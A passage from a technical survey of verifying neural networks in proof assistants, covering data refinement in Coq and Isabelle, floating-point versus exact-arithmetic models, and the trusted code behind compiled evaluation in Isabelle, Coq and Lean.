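| Layer | Multiply-accumulates with storage | Times computed without storage | Multiply-accumulates without storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (784 to 128) | 100,352 | 1,280 | 128,450,560 |
| Second (128 to 128) | 16,384 | 10 | 163,840 |
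| Third (128 to 10) | 1,280 | 1 | 1,280 |
| Total | 118,016 | | 128,615,680 |

That is about 1,090 times as much work. Coq's bytecode machine with hardware floats takes an estimated 0.3 microseconds per multiply-accumulate, so one image would take 39 seconds instead of 0.035. Each additional hidden layer of 128 values would multiply the total by about 128.

Lazy and eager evaluators avoid repeating an ordinary calculation, but they don't help here. The hidden layer is a function, which already counts as a value, so every call runs its body again.

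### Data refinement step by step

The usual solution is to keep both versions, one for proofs and one for execution, and prove that they agree. Here is how this works for the small network N from the beginning.

1. Choose an abstract type for the proofs. Here a matrix is a function from positions to numbers, so W₁(1, 1) = 1, W₁(1, 2) = −1, W₁(2, 1) = 2 and W₁(2, 2) = 1.
2. Choose a concrete type for execution, such as lists of rows. W₁ becomes [[1, −1], [2, 1]].
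3. Define a relation between the two. A matrix A and a list L are related if L has the right number of rows, each row has the right length, and the j-th number in the i-th row is A(i, j). Vectors get a similar relation.
4. Write a list version of each operation and prove that related inputs give related outputs. N needs three such lemmas, for multiplying a matrix by a vector, adding two vectors, and ReLU.
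5. Chain the lemmas. The output of one operation is the input of the next, so if the inputs and weights of the two networks are related, their outputs are too.

To prove N(3, 1) = 8, the kernel runs the list program on [3, 1]. It gets [2, 6] after the first layer and [8] after the second. The theorem from the fifth step relates [8] to the output of the mathematical network, which must therefore be 8. Data refinement supplies the second step in the scheme for proof by reflection described earlier, the proof that `run` agrees with the definition.

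Trained weights come from a file anyway, so it's better to write them as lists and define the abstract matrix from those lists. If a user instead defined W₁ as a function and had the kernel convert it into a list, the kernel would have to evaluate the slow version to get the fast one.

### CoqEAL

The CoqEAL library applies this method to algebra in Coq. It builds on SSReflect, a large library of formalised mathematics whose matrices are functions on pairs of indices. Coq represents such a function as one flat list of entries and traverses the list to read each entry. If each read covers half the list on average, reading all the weights in the digit classifier's first layer once would take about five billion steps. In practice the computation wouldn't start, because SSReflect locks these definitions to keep type-checking times reasonable, which prevents an evaluator from unfolding them.

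In *A refinement-based approach to computational algebra in Coq* (2012), Dénès, Mörtberg and Siles translate SSReflect matrices into lists of lists. They prove that different matrices never translate to the same list, and for each operation they prove a lemma such as "the translation of M + N is the list sum of the translations of M and N". They translate from abstract to concrete because lemmas in the other direction would have to cover arbitrary lists of lists, including badly formed ones, and would need conditions on their sizes. An SSReflect matrix has its dimensions in its type, so the lemmas need no such conditions.

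They also verify a faster algorithm, Winograd's variant of Strassen's method, which splits each matrix into four blocks and uses seven block products instead of the usual eight. They timed it by squaring integer matrices with `vm_compute`, and it was faster than the ordinary product. Their chart covers sizes up to around 200 and times up to around 100 seconds. An ordinary 200 × 200 product takes 8 million multiply-accumulates, so 100 seconds would be 12.5 microseconds each.

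This algorithm could speed up a network on a batch of images or a long text, where the inputs form a matrix. It wouldn't help with a single input, since each layer then multiplies a matrix by one vector and has to use every weight once anyway. The proof uses laws of exact arithmetic that fail for rounded numbers, so the faster product could give slightly different results in floating point.

In the 2012 library, the user writes every algorithm twice, once for each type. *Refinements for Free!* (Cohen, Dénès and Mörtberg, 2013) requires only one version, which takes the number or matrix type and its operations as parameters. The user proves theorems about the program with the abstract type filled in and runs it with the concrete type. The two versions must agree because of a principle called parametricity. A program that takes its data type as a parameter can only use the data through the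 operations it was given, so if the two sets of operations give related results, the program does too. Coq finds the proof for each program by searching a database of lemmas, although users still have to prove a few lemmas by hand, for example about pairs and about recursion on binary numbers.

Refinements can also be combined. SSReflect stores a fraction in lowest terms, together with a proof that it is, so each operation may require computing a greatest common divisor. Cohen and colleagues refine this type to any pair of integers with a nonzero denominator, where 1/2 and 2/4 represent the same number, and then replace the integers with Coq's binary ones. Together with the matrix refinement, this turns an abstract matrix of fractions into lists of pairs of binary integers.

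A correct refinement can still be a poor choice for a neural network. Adding two of these pairs multiplies their denominators. If a neuron has 784 weights with denominator 10⁹, like most of those imported into Isabelle, and its inputs are whole numbers, its weighted sum has denominator 10⁷⁰⁵⁶. A neuron in the next layer would combine 128 such values and reach a denominator with more than 900,000 digits. Storing whole numbers with one shared denominator for each layer would be much better, but it requires a different concrete type and new lemmas.

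CoqEAL is still available as a Coq package. Rocq's *package coq-coqeal* describes the library's refinement part as a framework for changing data representations during a proof.

### List and matrix networks in Isabelle

Of the two layer-based versions of the compass and line classifiers in Isabelle, Brucker and Stell likewise optimised the list version for execution and recommend the matrix version for reasoning about the model itself, such as proving theorems about all networks. The matrix version uses an existing Isabelle library that represents a matrix as its two dimensions and a function from positions to entries.

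The first lemmas cover single operations. One shows that the scalar product of two vectors equals the sum of the list of products, provided that both lists have the same length. Others establish similar equalities for vector addition and for multiplying a vector by a matrix, whether the lists hold the matrix's rows or its columns. Converting a matrix to a list and back always returns the same matrix, but recovering the same list after converting it to a matrix requires every row to have the same length.

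Other functions convert whole networks between the two versions. Brucker and Stell prove that a well-formed network remains well formed after conversion and that the two versions compute the same outputs. A general theorem about matrix networks therefore also applies to an imported list network, which is easier to evaluate, as the proofs about the line classifier showed.

### Materialization in TorchLean

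TorchLean defines a tensor, the general term for vectors, matrices and tables with more dimensions, by recursion on its shape. A tensor with no dimensions is a single number. A tensor with n entries along its first dimension is a function that takes an index from 0 to n − 1 and returns a tensor with one fewer dimension. A matrix is therefore a function from row indices to rows, and each row is a function from column indices to numbers. George and colleagues chose this form because it makes two tensors equal exactly when all their entries are equal. The definition also doesn't specify whether a computer stores a matrix row by row or column by column, so it can serve as the reference for different backends.

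These functions get slower to evaluate as training proceeds, because each step defines the new weights as the old weights minus a correction. If the old weights are a function, the new ones are a function that calls it, so after 1,000 steps, reading a single weight takes 1,000 nested calls. TorchLean solves this with what George and colleagues call materialization. It computes every entry once, stores the results in an array and returns a tensor that looks them up there. Materializing each hidden layer would also remove the repeated work counted above.

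Materialization needs less proof than switching to lists. The new tensor has the same entries as the old one, so it can replace it in any theorem, and the operations don't need second versions. However, the speedup applies to compiled Lean programs. Lean's logic defines an array as a wrapper around a list, so a kernel that unfolds this definition has to step through the list to find an entry.

### When functions work better than lists

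Imandra is an automated theorem prover whose language is a subset of OCaml. *Neural Networks in Imandra* (Desmartin, Passmore and Kommendentskaya, 2022) tries several matrix encodings in this prover. The encoding that worked best for region claims was the slowest to execute.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the encodings on ACAS Xu, a benchmark of aircraft collision avoidance networks with about 13,000 parameters each. With lists of lists, proofs of the benchmark's properties didn't finish. Imandra begins by unrolling recursive definitions and looking for an induction, which these properties don't need. With matrices as functions, Imandra could handle some of the networks after the researchers had removed the 90% of weights with the smallest magnitudes. A third encoding used records that contain a table of entries. With records, Imandra finished none of the pruned problems it had finished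 with functions, because the operations on records are recursive and split the proof into too many cases.

Functions did well because the inputs in a region claim are unknown, so there are no numbers to compute and store. Imandra's simplifier expands an entry only when needed and then reuses the result, which avoids the repeated work that makes functions slow in an ordinary program. Lists were better for theorems about all networks of a certain kind. For example, Imandra proved almost automatically, by induction on the network's structure, that a network with only positive weights is monotone, meaning that larger positive inputs give larger outputs.

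On one property, Imandra reached an answer for 39 of 41 pruned networks in a total of 10,453 seconds, and on another for 36 of 41 in 21,533 seconds. The remaining runs each hit a five-hour limit. All 75 answers were "satisfiable", which in this benchmark normally means that the prover found an input that violates the property. Reluplex, a solver designed for neural networks, found no violation of the second property in any of the 32 full networks listed for that property. Pruning had therefore probably changed the networks' behaviour, and results about the pruned versions don't carry over to the originals. No encoding worked for the full networks. *CheckINN* (2022), which describes the whole Imandra library, reports the same limit.

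Desmartin and colleagues expect their observations to also apply to Isabelle and Coq. That seems plausible for the length and shape of definitions, but less certain for proof times, which depended on how Imandra's simplifier shares its results.

### Costs and limits of refinement

Refinement requires one proof for each kind of operation. A transformer therefore needs more lemmas than a ReLU network, but a larger transformer of the same design needs no additional ones. The effort varies by lemma. In CoqEAL, the proof for one step of Winograd's method is two lines long because a tactic does the algebra, while extending the method to matrices of any size was a significant part of the work. Brucker and Stell's proofs about converting networks fill about 20 pages of their printed development.

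A better matrix type can't speed up the arithmetic on the entries. In *Performance Analysis of a Verified Linear Algebra Program in SML*, Aransay and Divasón tested this with Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, which they had verified in Isabelle. With matrices represented as functions, a 10 × 10 matrix took several minutes. They refined the functions to immutable arrays, which allow direct access to any entry, and generated Standard ML code. A 100 × 100 matrix of fractions then took 84.1 seconds with an optimising compiler, while the commercial program Mathematica took 0.25 seconds for the same task, also with exact arithmetic.

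A profile of a smaller run, on a 70 × 70 matrix, shows why. Of 18.39 seconds, about 12.8 went into division and remainder operations on large integers, which the program needs to handle its fractions. The two matrix operations in the profile took 0.01 seconds each, so even an ideal matrix layout would have made almost no difference. When Aransay and Divasón replaced the fractions with machine floating-point numbers, the time for a 100 × 100 matrix with the Poly/ML compiler fell from 200.9 seconds to 0.2. But treating rounded numbers as exact reals is inconsistent, so Isabelle can't safely use those results as theorems. The version in the Archive of Formal Proofs, described in Divasón and Aransay (2025), *Gauss-Jordan algorithm and its applications*, also relies on the refinement to immutable arrays.

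How matrices are stored matters more once the arithmetic is fast, as in the Coq matrix benchmark with hardware floats. Replacing the lists in that benchmark with persistent arrays could make it at most about 13 times faster, even if reading an entry took no time.

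## Exact-arithmetic models and float32 networks

An exact-arithmetic model is a version of a network defined over real or rational numbers, with no rounding. Most of the theorems described so far are about such models, but trained networks run in float32 or shorter formats and therefore compute different functions. In an ordinary network, their outputs usually differ only in the last digits, but nothing in the exact model limits the difference.

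*Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot, 2022) uses Isabelle to define a loss function that measures how badly a planned movement breaks a rule, and to prove the function's properties over the real numbers. Isabelle then generates OCaml code, which calculates with floats. The loss function contains a smooth version of the maximum, γ·ln(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ)), which the paper proves approaches the larger of a and b as γ approaches 0. For a = 1, b = 0 and γ = 0.001, the exact value is 1 to many digits. In binary64 the same formula gives infinity, because e¹⁰⁰⁰ is too large for the format.

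### Where the two networks differ

Float32 has 24 significant bits, so it contains every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 but only the even ones just above that. The number 2²⁴ + 1 is halfway between two float32 numbers, and the rule for ties rounds it down to 2²⁴. Therefore

(2²⁴ + 1) + 1 = 2²⁴, but 2²⁴ + (1 + 1) = 2²⁴ + 2.

A neuron in a large network adds up thousands of products, and the software determines the order. A simple loop on a CPU adds them from left to right. A GPU splits the list, sums the parts in parallel and then adds those sums together. The split can depend on the library, the hardware and the number of inputs processed together.

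Many processors also have a fused multiply-add instruction, which computes wx + s with one rounding instead of two, and a compiler may use it even if the programmer did not request it. Exponentials are even less predictable. George and colleagues point out that IEEE 754 largely leaves such functions to software libraries, because finding the correctly rounded result can take far more precision than the format has. Two machines that give the same result for every addition can therefore give different results for a softmax.

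Shorter formats make all this worse. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has only 8 significant bits, so 256 + 1 already gives 256.

### How large the error can be

Barring overflow and underflow, one float32 operation changes its result by a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In a dot product of length n, each product goes through at most n roundings: one for the multiplication and up to n − 1 for the additions. Together these change it by a factor of at most (1 + u)ⁿ, which gives the standard bound

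|computed − exact| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|),

provided that nu is less than 1. For n = 4096, nu is 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024. The bound holds for every order of additions, with or without fused operations, because no order puts a product through more than n roundings. If the software is known to add in pairs, then pairs of pairs and so on, each product goes through only 13 roundings, and the bound falls to about 8 × 10⁻⁷. In pure bfloat16, nu would be 16 and the bound wouldn't apply at all.

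The error bound is proportional to the sum of the terms' absolute values, which can be much larger than the result. In float32, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, although the exact answer is 1. The bound allows an error of about 6 here, so it is correct but not very useful.

Errors from one layer also enter the next. If the absolute values of a neuron's weights add up to at most L, an error of at most e in every input becomes an error of at most L·e, plus the neuron's own rounding error. ReLU never enlarges an error. With L = 10, an error of one millionth could grow to 10,000 over ten layers. Real errors mostly cancel and stay far below this, but a proof has to cover the worst case unless it uses more information about the weights and values.

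Exact fractions have no rounding errors, but they get longer. Suppose all weights, biases and inputs are multiples of 2⁻³⁰. The first layer's outputs are then multiples of 2⁻⁶⁰, and the second layer's are multiples of 2⁻⁹⁰. After 100 layers, a value can have 3,030 bits after the binary point. Multiplying longer numbers takes longer, so the total time grows roughly with the square of the depth. Attention lengthens numbers much faster because it multiplies computed values by each other, which at least doubles their length in every attention layer. After 30 attention layers, a single number could need more than 30 billion bits, even if softmax could be computed exactly.

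### Verified claims that failed on real networks

A rounding error matters when a claim holds by a tiny margin, and an attacker can search for such cases. Jia and Rinard (2020) did this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, using MIPVerify, a program that decides whether any small change to an image could alter its classification. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on small photographs. For each test image, they reduced the brightness until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then used MIPVerify to find the altered image closest to being misclassified. They added random noise of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step to that image until the network's answer changed.

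Jia and Rinard tried 64 images on five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs, and found a counterexample to MIPVerify's claim in 82 of the 320 cases. One GPU implementation, which uses a faster but less accurate algorithm than the others, produced 32 of these. They warn that verifying the claim for changes of up to 0.1 and relying on it only up to 0.09999 guarantees nothing, since an attacker who chooses the weights can amplify the rounding error.

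MIPVerify's solver itself uses rounded arithmetic, so some of these failures could be mistakes about the exact model that a proof assistant wouldn't make. But *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier can be right about the exact network and still wrong about the deployed one, and this problem affects proof assistants too.

The demonstration used a digit classifier with an added neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 1 in exact arithmetic and in binary64, but 0 in float32, and the 0 triggers a backdoor that changes the classification. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. A kernel-checked theorem about the exact model would be true but would not reveal the backdoor.

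Three further networks detect the order of additions. In PyTorch on a GPU, changing only the batch size from one image to ten raised the accuracy of one of them from 0.11% to 98.11%.

Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the three order backdoors. That order backdoor never activated in the eight environments they tried, so the second failure concerns orders that software could use but that they did not observe.

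Training is unlikely to produce such neurons by accident, and a verifier that applied the general rounding bound would have detected them. The hardest detector adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴, which gives 512 in exact arithmetic. With n = 514, the bound allows an error of about 1,028, so the verifier would have to consider every output from −516 to 1,540, including 0, which triggers the backdoor. The actual verifiers missed the backdoor because their intervals covered the exact result and the rounding errors of one order of addition, but not those of other orders.

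### Theorems about floating-point networks

A network's definition can include rounding instead of treating it as an error. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines a network whose neurons multiply, add the products from left to right and add the bias last, rounding to the nearest float after every step. Because the order is fixed, each input determines a single output.

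The function a float32 network computes can behave very differently from its exact counterpart. Isabelle's compass network uses the identity as its activation function, so its exact model is a single linear formula. Hwang and colleagues prove that floating-point networks with only identity activations can match any rounded real function on all float inputs between −1 and 1, because rounding alone makes them nonlinear. Their theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but not that training would find it.

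Constructions over the real numbers can fail in the other direction. Hwang and colleagues give the example

½(ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)),

which always equals the smaller of x and y in exact arithmetic. In float32, with x = 1 and y = 2⁻²⁶, both x + y and x − y round to 1, and the formula gives 0.

For region claims, a fixed order of operations allows slightly narrower intervals. An interval that must contain the exact result has to round its lower end down and its upper end up. If it only has to contain the network's own float results, it can use the network's rounding at both ends, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. These intervals apply to the network that runs, provided that it uses the fixed order and its activation functions match the definition. Hwang and colleagues concentrate on correctly rounded activation functions, while ordinary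 software often computes sigmoid and similar functions in more complicated ways.

### Proving an error bound

A user can keep the exact model and prove that the float32 network stays close to it. George and colleagues support this in TorchLean with a model of float32 that performs each operation on real numbers and then rounds the result. Each operation has a lemma that derives an error bound for its output from the bounds for its inputs, and induction over the computation graph gives a bound E for the whole network. If the exact model's highest score is more than 2E above the next, the float32 network must choose the same class. The 0.001 tolerance for the compass network in Isabelle, by contrast, was checked only on four test inputs and doesn't bound the error on others.

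If the lemma for a neuron is the dot-product bound above, the theorem covers every order of additions. But E grows with depth. This approach is probably the most convenient for a shallow network with clear margins, but for a deep one E may well exceed any margin the network has.

### Running float32 inside the logic

An executable model of float32 lets the kernel compute the network's actual output bits for a fixed order of operations. TorchLean's IEEE32Exec is a set of Lean functions on 32-bit patterns, including infinities, both zeros and the very small numbers that float32 stores with reduced precision. George and colleagues prove that its core operations return the correctly rounded real result as long as results stay finite, so the error lemmas also apply to IEEE32Exec. For Coq, Flocq provides formats, rounding functions on the reals and operations that the kernel can run. Lean's built-in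 definition of `Float32` now serves the same purpose.

Emulation is slow. In Coq's bytecode machine, the matrix benchmark took about 22 times as long with emulated floats as with hardware floats.

Coq's hardware floats are binary64, but they can reproduce float32 arithmetic. The user performs one operation in binary64 and then rounds the result to 24 bits. Rounding twice can go wrong if the first rounding lands exactly halfway between two float32 numbers, since the second then has to break a tie that didn't exist. For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, this cannot happen if the longer format has at least twice as many bits as the shorter one, plus two. Here the condition is

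53 ≥ 2·24 + 2 = 50,

so it holds. Multiplication is the easiest case, because the product of two 24-bit numbers has at most 48 bits and binary64 stores it exactly. For addition, either the exact sum fits into 53 bits or one number is so small that the sum is nowhere near a halfway point.

The second rounding has to follow every operation. Adding a whole dot product in binary64 and rounding once at the end wouldn't reproduce the float32 network's computation, though it would usually be more accurate. The condition also doesn't cover fused multiply-add. For example, if w = x = 1 + 2⁻¹² and s = 2⁻⁶⁰, the product wx is 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴, exactly halfway between two adjacent float32 numbers. Adding s puts the exact sum just above that point, so a fused operation rounds up. In binary64, adding s leaves the product unchanged, and the second rounding breaks the tie downwards.

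Coq has no primitive conversion to float32, so someone would have to build the second rounding from other operations and prove it correct, including for very large and very small results. This would probably be worth doing, because arithmetic took only about 22 of the 298 nanoseconds per multiply-accumulate in Coq's matrix benchmark. Even if the extra rounding made the arithmetic ten times slower, each multiply-accumulate would take about 0.5 microseconds.

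### Networks that use only integers

A network that uses only integers avoids the problem. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless it overflows. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 2¹⁴ in absolute value, so a 32-bit integer can hold the sum of more than 130,000 such products. Coq's 63-bit integers can hold far more. The kernel and the GPU can therefore compute exactly the same function, and the theorem needs no error bound.

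Floating-point hardware can run such a network exactly. Jia and Rinard propose making all activations multiples of a number s₀ and all weights multiples of s₁, with s₀s₁ more than twice the largest possible rounding error. The exact result is a multiple of s₀s₁, so rounding the computed result to the nearest such multiple recovers it. If the weights and activations are signed 8-bit integers, float32 can sum as many as 1,024 products without rounding, since every partial sum is an integer of magnitude at most 2²⁴.

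An 8-bit quantized network has to scale its large integer sums back to 8 bits between layers. Multiplying by a floating-point number reintroduces floating-point rounding. An integer multiplication followed by dropping a fixed number of bits can be reproduced exactly, but the definition in the proof assistant must use the same rounding rule, including for ties. Many networks described as quantized store their weights as small integers but convert them to floats before multiplying, so they still have floating-point rounding. Exponentials and square roots in a transformer would also need integer replacements, such as lookup tables.

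Quantizing a network also changes it, so its accuracy has to be measured again. The theorem is then about the quantized network, and applies only if people deploy that version.

The times below are rough estimates for one multiply-accumulate in Coq's bytecode machine.

| Approach | Orders of addition covered | Estimated time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model with a proved error bound | All, with the general bound | Grows with the length of the fractions | The bound can exceed the margin in deep networks |
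| Emulated floats | One | About 6.6 µs | Slow |
| Binary64 with a second rounding | One | Perhaps 0.5 µs | Doesn't reproduce fused operations |
| Integers only | All, without overflow | Perhaps 0.3 µs, as for hardware floats | Requires a different network |

### What no model of a GPU run covers

George and colleagues explicitly assume that the machine's addition, multiplication and ReLU agree with the Lean functions of IEEE32Exec on finite values. They don't prove this for any processor, so a theorem about a deployed network holds only under that assumption.

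A GPU's result can differ from a float32 model's even when their individual operations agree. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, may choose between several implementations of a matrix product, and the choice affects the order of additions. That order can also vary from run to run. TorchLean can enforce a fixed order for some operations but not all. Compilers can fuse or reorder operations, some settings replace very small numbers with zero, and the GPU's exponential may differ from TorchLean's. None of the float32 models described here derives these choices from the code the GPU runs.

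Specialised matrix units typically multiply 16-bit numbers and accumulate several products at once in a longer format, so a model that rounds after every float32 operation describes a different calculation.

FlashAttention, a fused attention algorithm, computes attention in small tiles to reduce memory traffic. George and colleagues prove in Lean that their specification of it equals ordinary attention, but they deliberately leave tile sizes out of the specification. On a GPU, tile sizes affect the order of additions and therefore the rounding, which the theorem does not cover. George and colleagues test the CUDA version against ordinary attention and assume rather than prove that it is correct.

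## What must be trusted when the evaluation is compiled

A theorem about a float32 network depends on assumptions about the processor. If the proof assistant runs the network as compiled code, the theorem also depends on the software that produces and runs that code. Isabelle's `eval`, Coq's `native_compute` and Lean's `native_decide` all run compiled code, but they add different amounts of software to the trusted computing base. Only two record this dependence where a reader would normally look for it.

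### Isabelle: the code generator and its settings

Isabelle generates code from theorems of the form "this function applied to these arguments equals that expression". It can first transform these equations by proving new ones. It then translates them into a small intermediate language and prints the result as Standard ML. According to Haftmann, only the translation and printing happen outside the logic, to minimize the code that users must trust. `eval` also relies on the ML compiler and runtime system, and on a big-integer library if the setup uses ML's own integers.

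When Isabelle uses `eval` to prove that the compass network recognises the north-west arrow, the kernel checks none of the 39 multiply-accumulates and accepts the generated program's result of "true". The manual warns that soundness "depends crucially on the correctness of the code generator setup", which includes changes that users make. A user can instruct the generator to print a type or function as any piece of ML, and Isabelle doesn't check that the ML matches the original. Haftmann calls such instructions "completely axiomatic" and advises users to avoid writing their own.

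Translating real numbers to machine floats in the compiled code is attractive for neural networks because it is fast, but it can make Isabelle's logic inconsistent. It made Aransay and Divasón's matrix program about a thousand times faster. In binary64, however, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so `eval` could prove that 1/10 + 2/10 differs from 3/10. The simplifier proves that they are equal, and Isabelle could derive any statement from these two theorems.

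The oracle label passes to every theorem that uses the result, and the command `thm_oracles` shows it. The label identifies the evaluation procedure but not the printing instructions in effect when it ran, so a reader has to find those in the source files.

Compiled code can also help without being trusted as an oracle. In one of Haftmann's examples, compiled ML code divides a 44-digit number by 7, and Isabelle uses the answer only as a hint. The simplifier multiplies the answer by 7 and confirms that the result is the original number, so the proof of the final theorem uses only ordinary inferences. This approach saves no work for a single weighted sum, because checking the answer means adding up the same products again.

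### Coq: a marker in the proof

Using `native_compute` also requires trusting Coq's translation into OCaml, the OCaml compiler and runtime, and the code that loads the compiled program and compares its results. Users can't replace functions with their own OCaml code. Coq's kernel is itself an OCaml program, so checking any proof already requires some trust in the compiler. `vm_compute` doesn't use the OCaml compiler for the evaluation, but it requires trusting a bytecode translator and an interpreter written in C.

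Coq's bytecode and native-code evaluators each leave a marker in the proof expression, `<:` for bytecode and `<<:` for native code. `Print Assumptions`, the usual command for auditing a theorem, doesn't list these markers. If a network uses only Coq's binary integers, a theorem about its output can have an empty list of assumptions even though the kernel compiled and ran an OCaml program to check it.

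Coq's separate proof checker, `coqchk`, contains neither the bytecode machine nor the native compiler, so rechecking a theorem with it removes the need to trust either. Rechecking can take much longer, though. In the primality test that Boespflug and colleagues timed, lazy reduction took 72 times as long as native code. At that ratio, a proof that needs an hour of native computation would take three days to recheck.

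Native code isn't available everywhere either. Version 9.2 of Rocq (formerly Coq), released in March 2026, restored `native_compute` for builds with OCaml 5, but according to the release notes it depends on architecture-specific code and works only on some x86 setups.

### Lean: one axiom per computation

When `native_decide` runs a program that returns `true`, it adds an axiom that the evaluated expression equals `true`, according to Lean's documentation of the underlying function. The trusted computing base then includes Lean's compiler, its interpreter for code not compiled in advance, the runtime and its arithmetic library, and a C compiler for the compiled parts.

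Until early 2026, every such proof depended on the same two axioms, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`, and the kernel called the compiled code. Since version 4.29.0, each computation has had its own axiom, according to the Lean (2026) release notes of 27 March. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) shows a theorem whose axiom list gained `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`. Users can click that name in an editor to reach the tactic that created it.

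The new design makes a theorem about a network easier to audit. The reader can see in the axiom exactly which calculation they have to believe, such as that a certain program returns "true" for these weights and this image. Someone could later try to prove the same equation in the kernel with `decide`. An independent checker can also treat the axiom as an assumption and check everything else without running Lean's compiled code. However, a user who proves 318 test images robust one at a time adds 318 axioms to the list, whereas a single program that checks all of them adds one.

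A reader can't tell from the axiom which functions the compiler replaced. In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) argued that users of `native_decide` trust "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". He named three attributes that a library can attach to a function. With `csimp`, the compiler substitutes another function that has been proved equal to the original. `implemented_by` makes a substitution without a proof, and `extern` calls code in another language, usually C. He considered the axiom list nearly useless for judging trust, except to confirm that a proof doesn't use native computation. He wrote this before the change to separate axioms, but the three attributes still exist.

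| | Isabelle `eval` | Coq `native_compute` | Lean `native_decide` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Code generator, outside the logic in its last two steps | Kernel's translation to OCaml | Lean's compiler |
| Compiler and runtime | ML compiler and runtime | OCaml compiler and runtime | Lean's interpreter and runtime, plus a C compiler |
| User replacements | Custom printing instructions, unchecked | None | `csimp` with a proof, `implemented_by` and `extern` without |
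| Record | Oracle label on the theorem | Marker in the proof, absent from `Print Assumptions` | One axiom per computation |

### Mathlib's rules

Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, doesn't accept proofs by `native_decide`. Reviewers long had to enforce this rule themselves. In May 2025, Rothgang (2025) pointed out in *Linter for native_decide* that the library's automated checks did not catch violations, and he soon posted a linter, a program that scans source files for forbidden patterns. Damiano Testa replied that it should perhaps look for the axiom the tactic relies on instead of the tactic itself. A search for the word `native_decide` would miss a user calling the underlying function under another name.

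A daily run of the independent checker nanoda does examine axioms. Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, quotes its January 2026 settings, which permitted Lean's three standard axioms and `Lean.trustCompiler` but not `Lean.ofReduceBool`. Because `native_decide` needed `Lean.ofReduceBool` at the time, the run would still have caught a proof that used it. A list of permitted axioms should work even better since Lean 4.29.0, because the name of a new computation's axiom can't already be on the list.

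The rule doesn't bind projects outside mathlib. A verified network could live in its own repository, use mathlib's theorems and still rely on `native_decide`.

### Documented failures in Coq

The version 8.20 edition of Coq's list of critical bugs includes 19 fixed bugs in its section on the kernel's three evaluators. Seventeen affected the bytecode machine, native compilation or both, and the other two affected only lazy conversion. Several are the bugs in primitive numbers and arrays described earlier, but others were unrelated to arithmetic.

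One bug came from how Coq's native compiler translated names. Coq allows Greek letters in names, so the compiler rewrote α as `__U03b1_` for OCaml. If a user also defined something called `__U03b1_`, both got the same OCaml name, and the user could exploit this to prove that true equals false. The developers fixed the bug in 2016 by changing the translation.

A second bug lasted from version 8.5 to 8.16.0. When the native evaluator compared two function types, it compared the wrong parts of them. The developers rate the risk as "systematic", meaning that no rare circumstances were needed to trigger it.

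In Coq versions 8.11 to 8.17.1, native evaluation could read back a function as an arbitrary floating-point number, which allowed a proof of a contradiction. This bug matters more for networks because it affected primitive floats with `native_compute`, the combination a user would choose for speed. In version 8.13.0, floating-point operations in the bytecode machine could overflow a buffer and run arbitrary code. The developers fixed this in 8.13.1.

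The bytecode machine also confused the constructors of data types that had more than 256 of them, until a fix in 2015. People rarely write such types by hand, but a program that generates definitions can easily produce them.

A related bug was still open in the 8.20 list. Very large records, groups of recursive functions or nested local definitions can overflow a buffer in the bytecode machine. An importer that wrote each of a network's 100,000 weights as its own local definition might produce this kind of input. Storing the weights in a list or an array avoids the problem.

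### Documented failures in Lean

In September 2026, Lean accepted a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces it to `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a function that returns part of a string. If the starting position is extremely large, the function's definition in the logic returns the empty string, but the compiled version returns the whole string, presumably because such a position doesn't fit into a machine word and the compiled code handles that case separately.

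Suppose the string is "abc". Unfolding the definition proves that the piece is empty, and running the compiled code proves that it is "abc". Together these imply that "abc" is the empty string, a contradiction from which every statement follows. Trail of Bits, which found the mismatch while testing GPT-5.6 on code review, emphasises that the kernel was not at fault.

Lean users had already constructed a different kind of contradiction in 2025, using a function that read a counter of how much work Lean had done. In Lean's logic, a function always returns the same value for the same argument. But the counter advanced between the two times `native_decide` ran the function, so it proved that the two values differed. An earlier version used random numbers and failed a quarter of the time. A separate checking tool for Lean now includes a test for this trick.

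A GPU routine could accidentally cause the same contradiction. Suppose a library used `extern` to implement a Lean function with a GPU matrix product. If the GPU added the numbers in a different order on the second run, `native_decide` could prove that the product differs from itself.

The Lean 4.29.0 release notes also list a crash that occurred when compiled code divided the most negative machine integer by −1. On a 64-bit machine that integer is −2⁶³, and the exact answer, 2⁶³, is one more than the largest signed integer. A crash does not make Lean accept a false theorem, but this one shows that an operation as basic as division had an untested case.

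### How likely is a wrong theorem?

The first argument for accepting compiled evaluation is that people already trust compilers. The OCaml compiler builds Coq's kernel, and an ML compiler builds Isabelle's. Millions of ordinary programs also test the addition and multiplication instructions that a network uses. Most of the documented failures needed strange names, enormous positions or functions written to cheat, and an honest calculation of a weighted sum should contain none of these.

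An accidental error would also have to produce the desired answer. Suppose a lemma states that ten outputs agree with TensorFlow's to six decimal places. A random arithmetic error would almost certainly break the agreement, and the proof would fail. This argument is weaker for region claims, because a program that computes bounds and checks that they are positive could get a bound wrong in either direction, and its one-word answer would not reveal the mistake.

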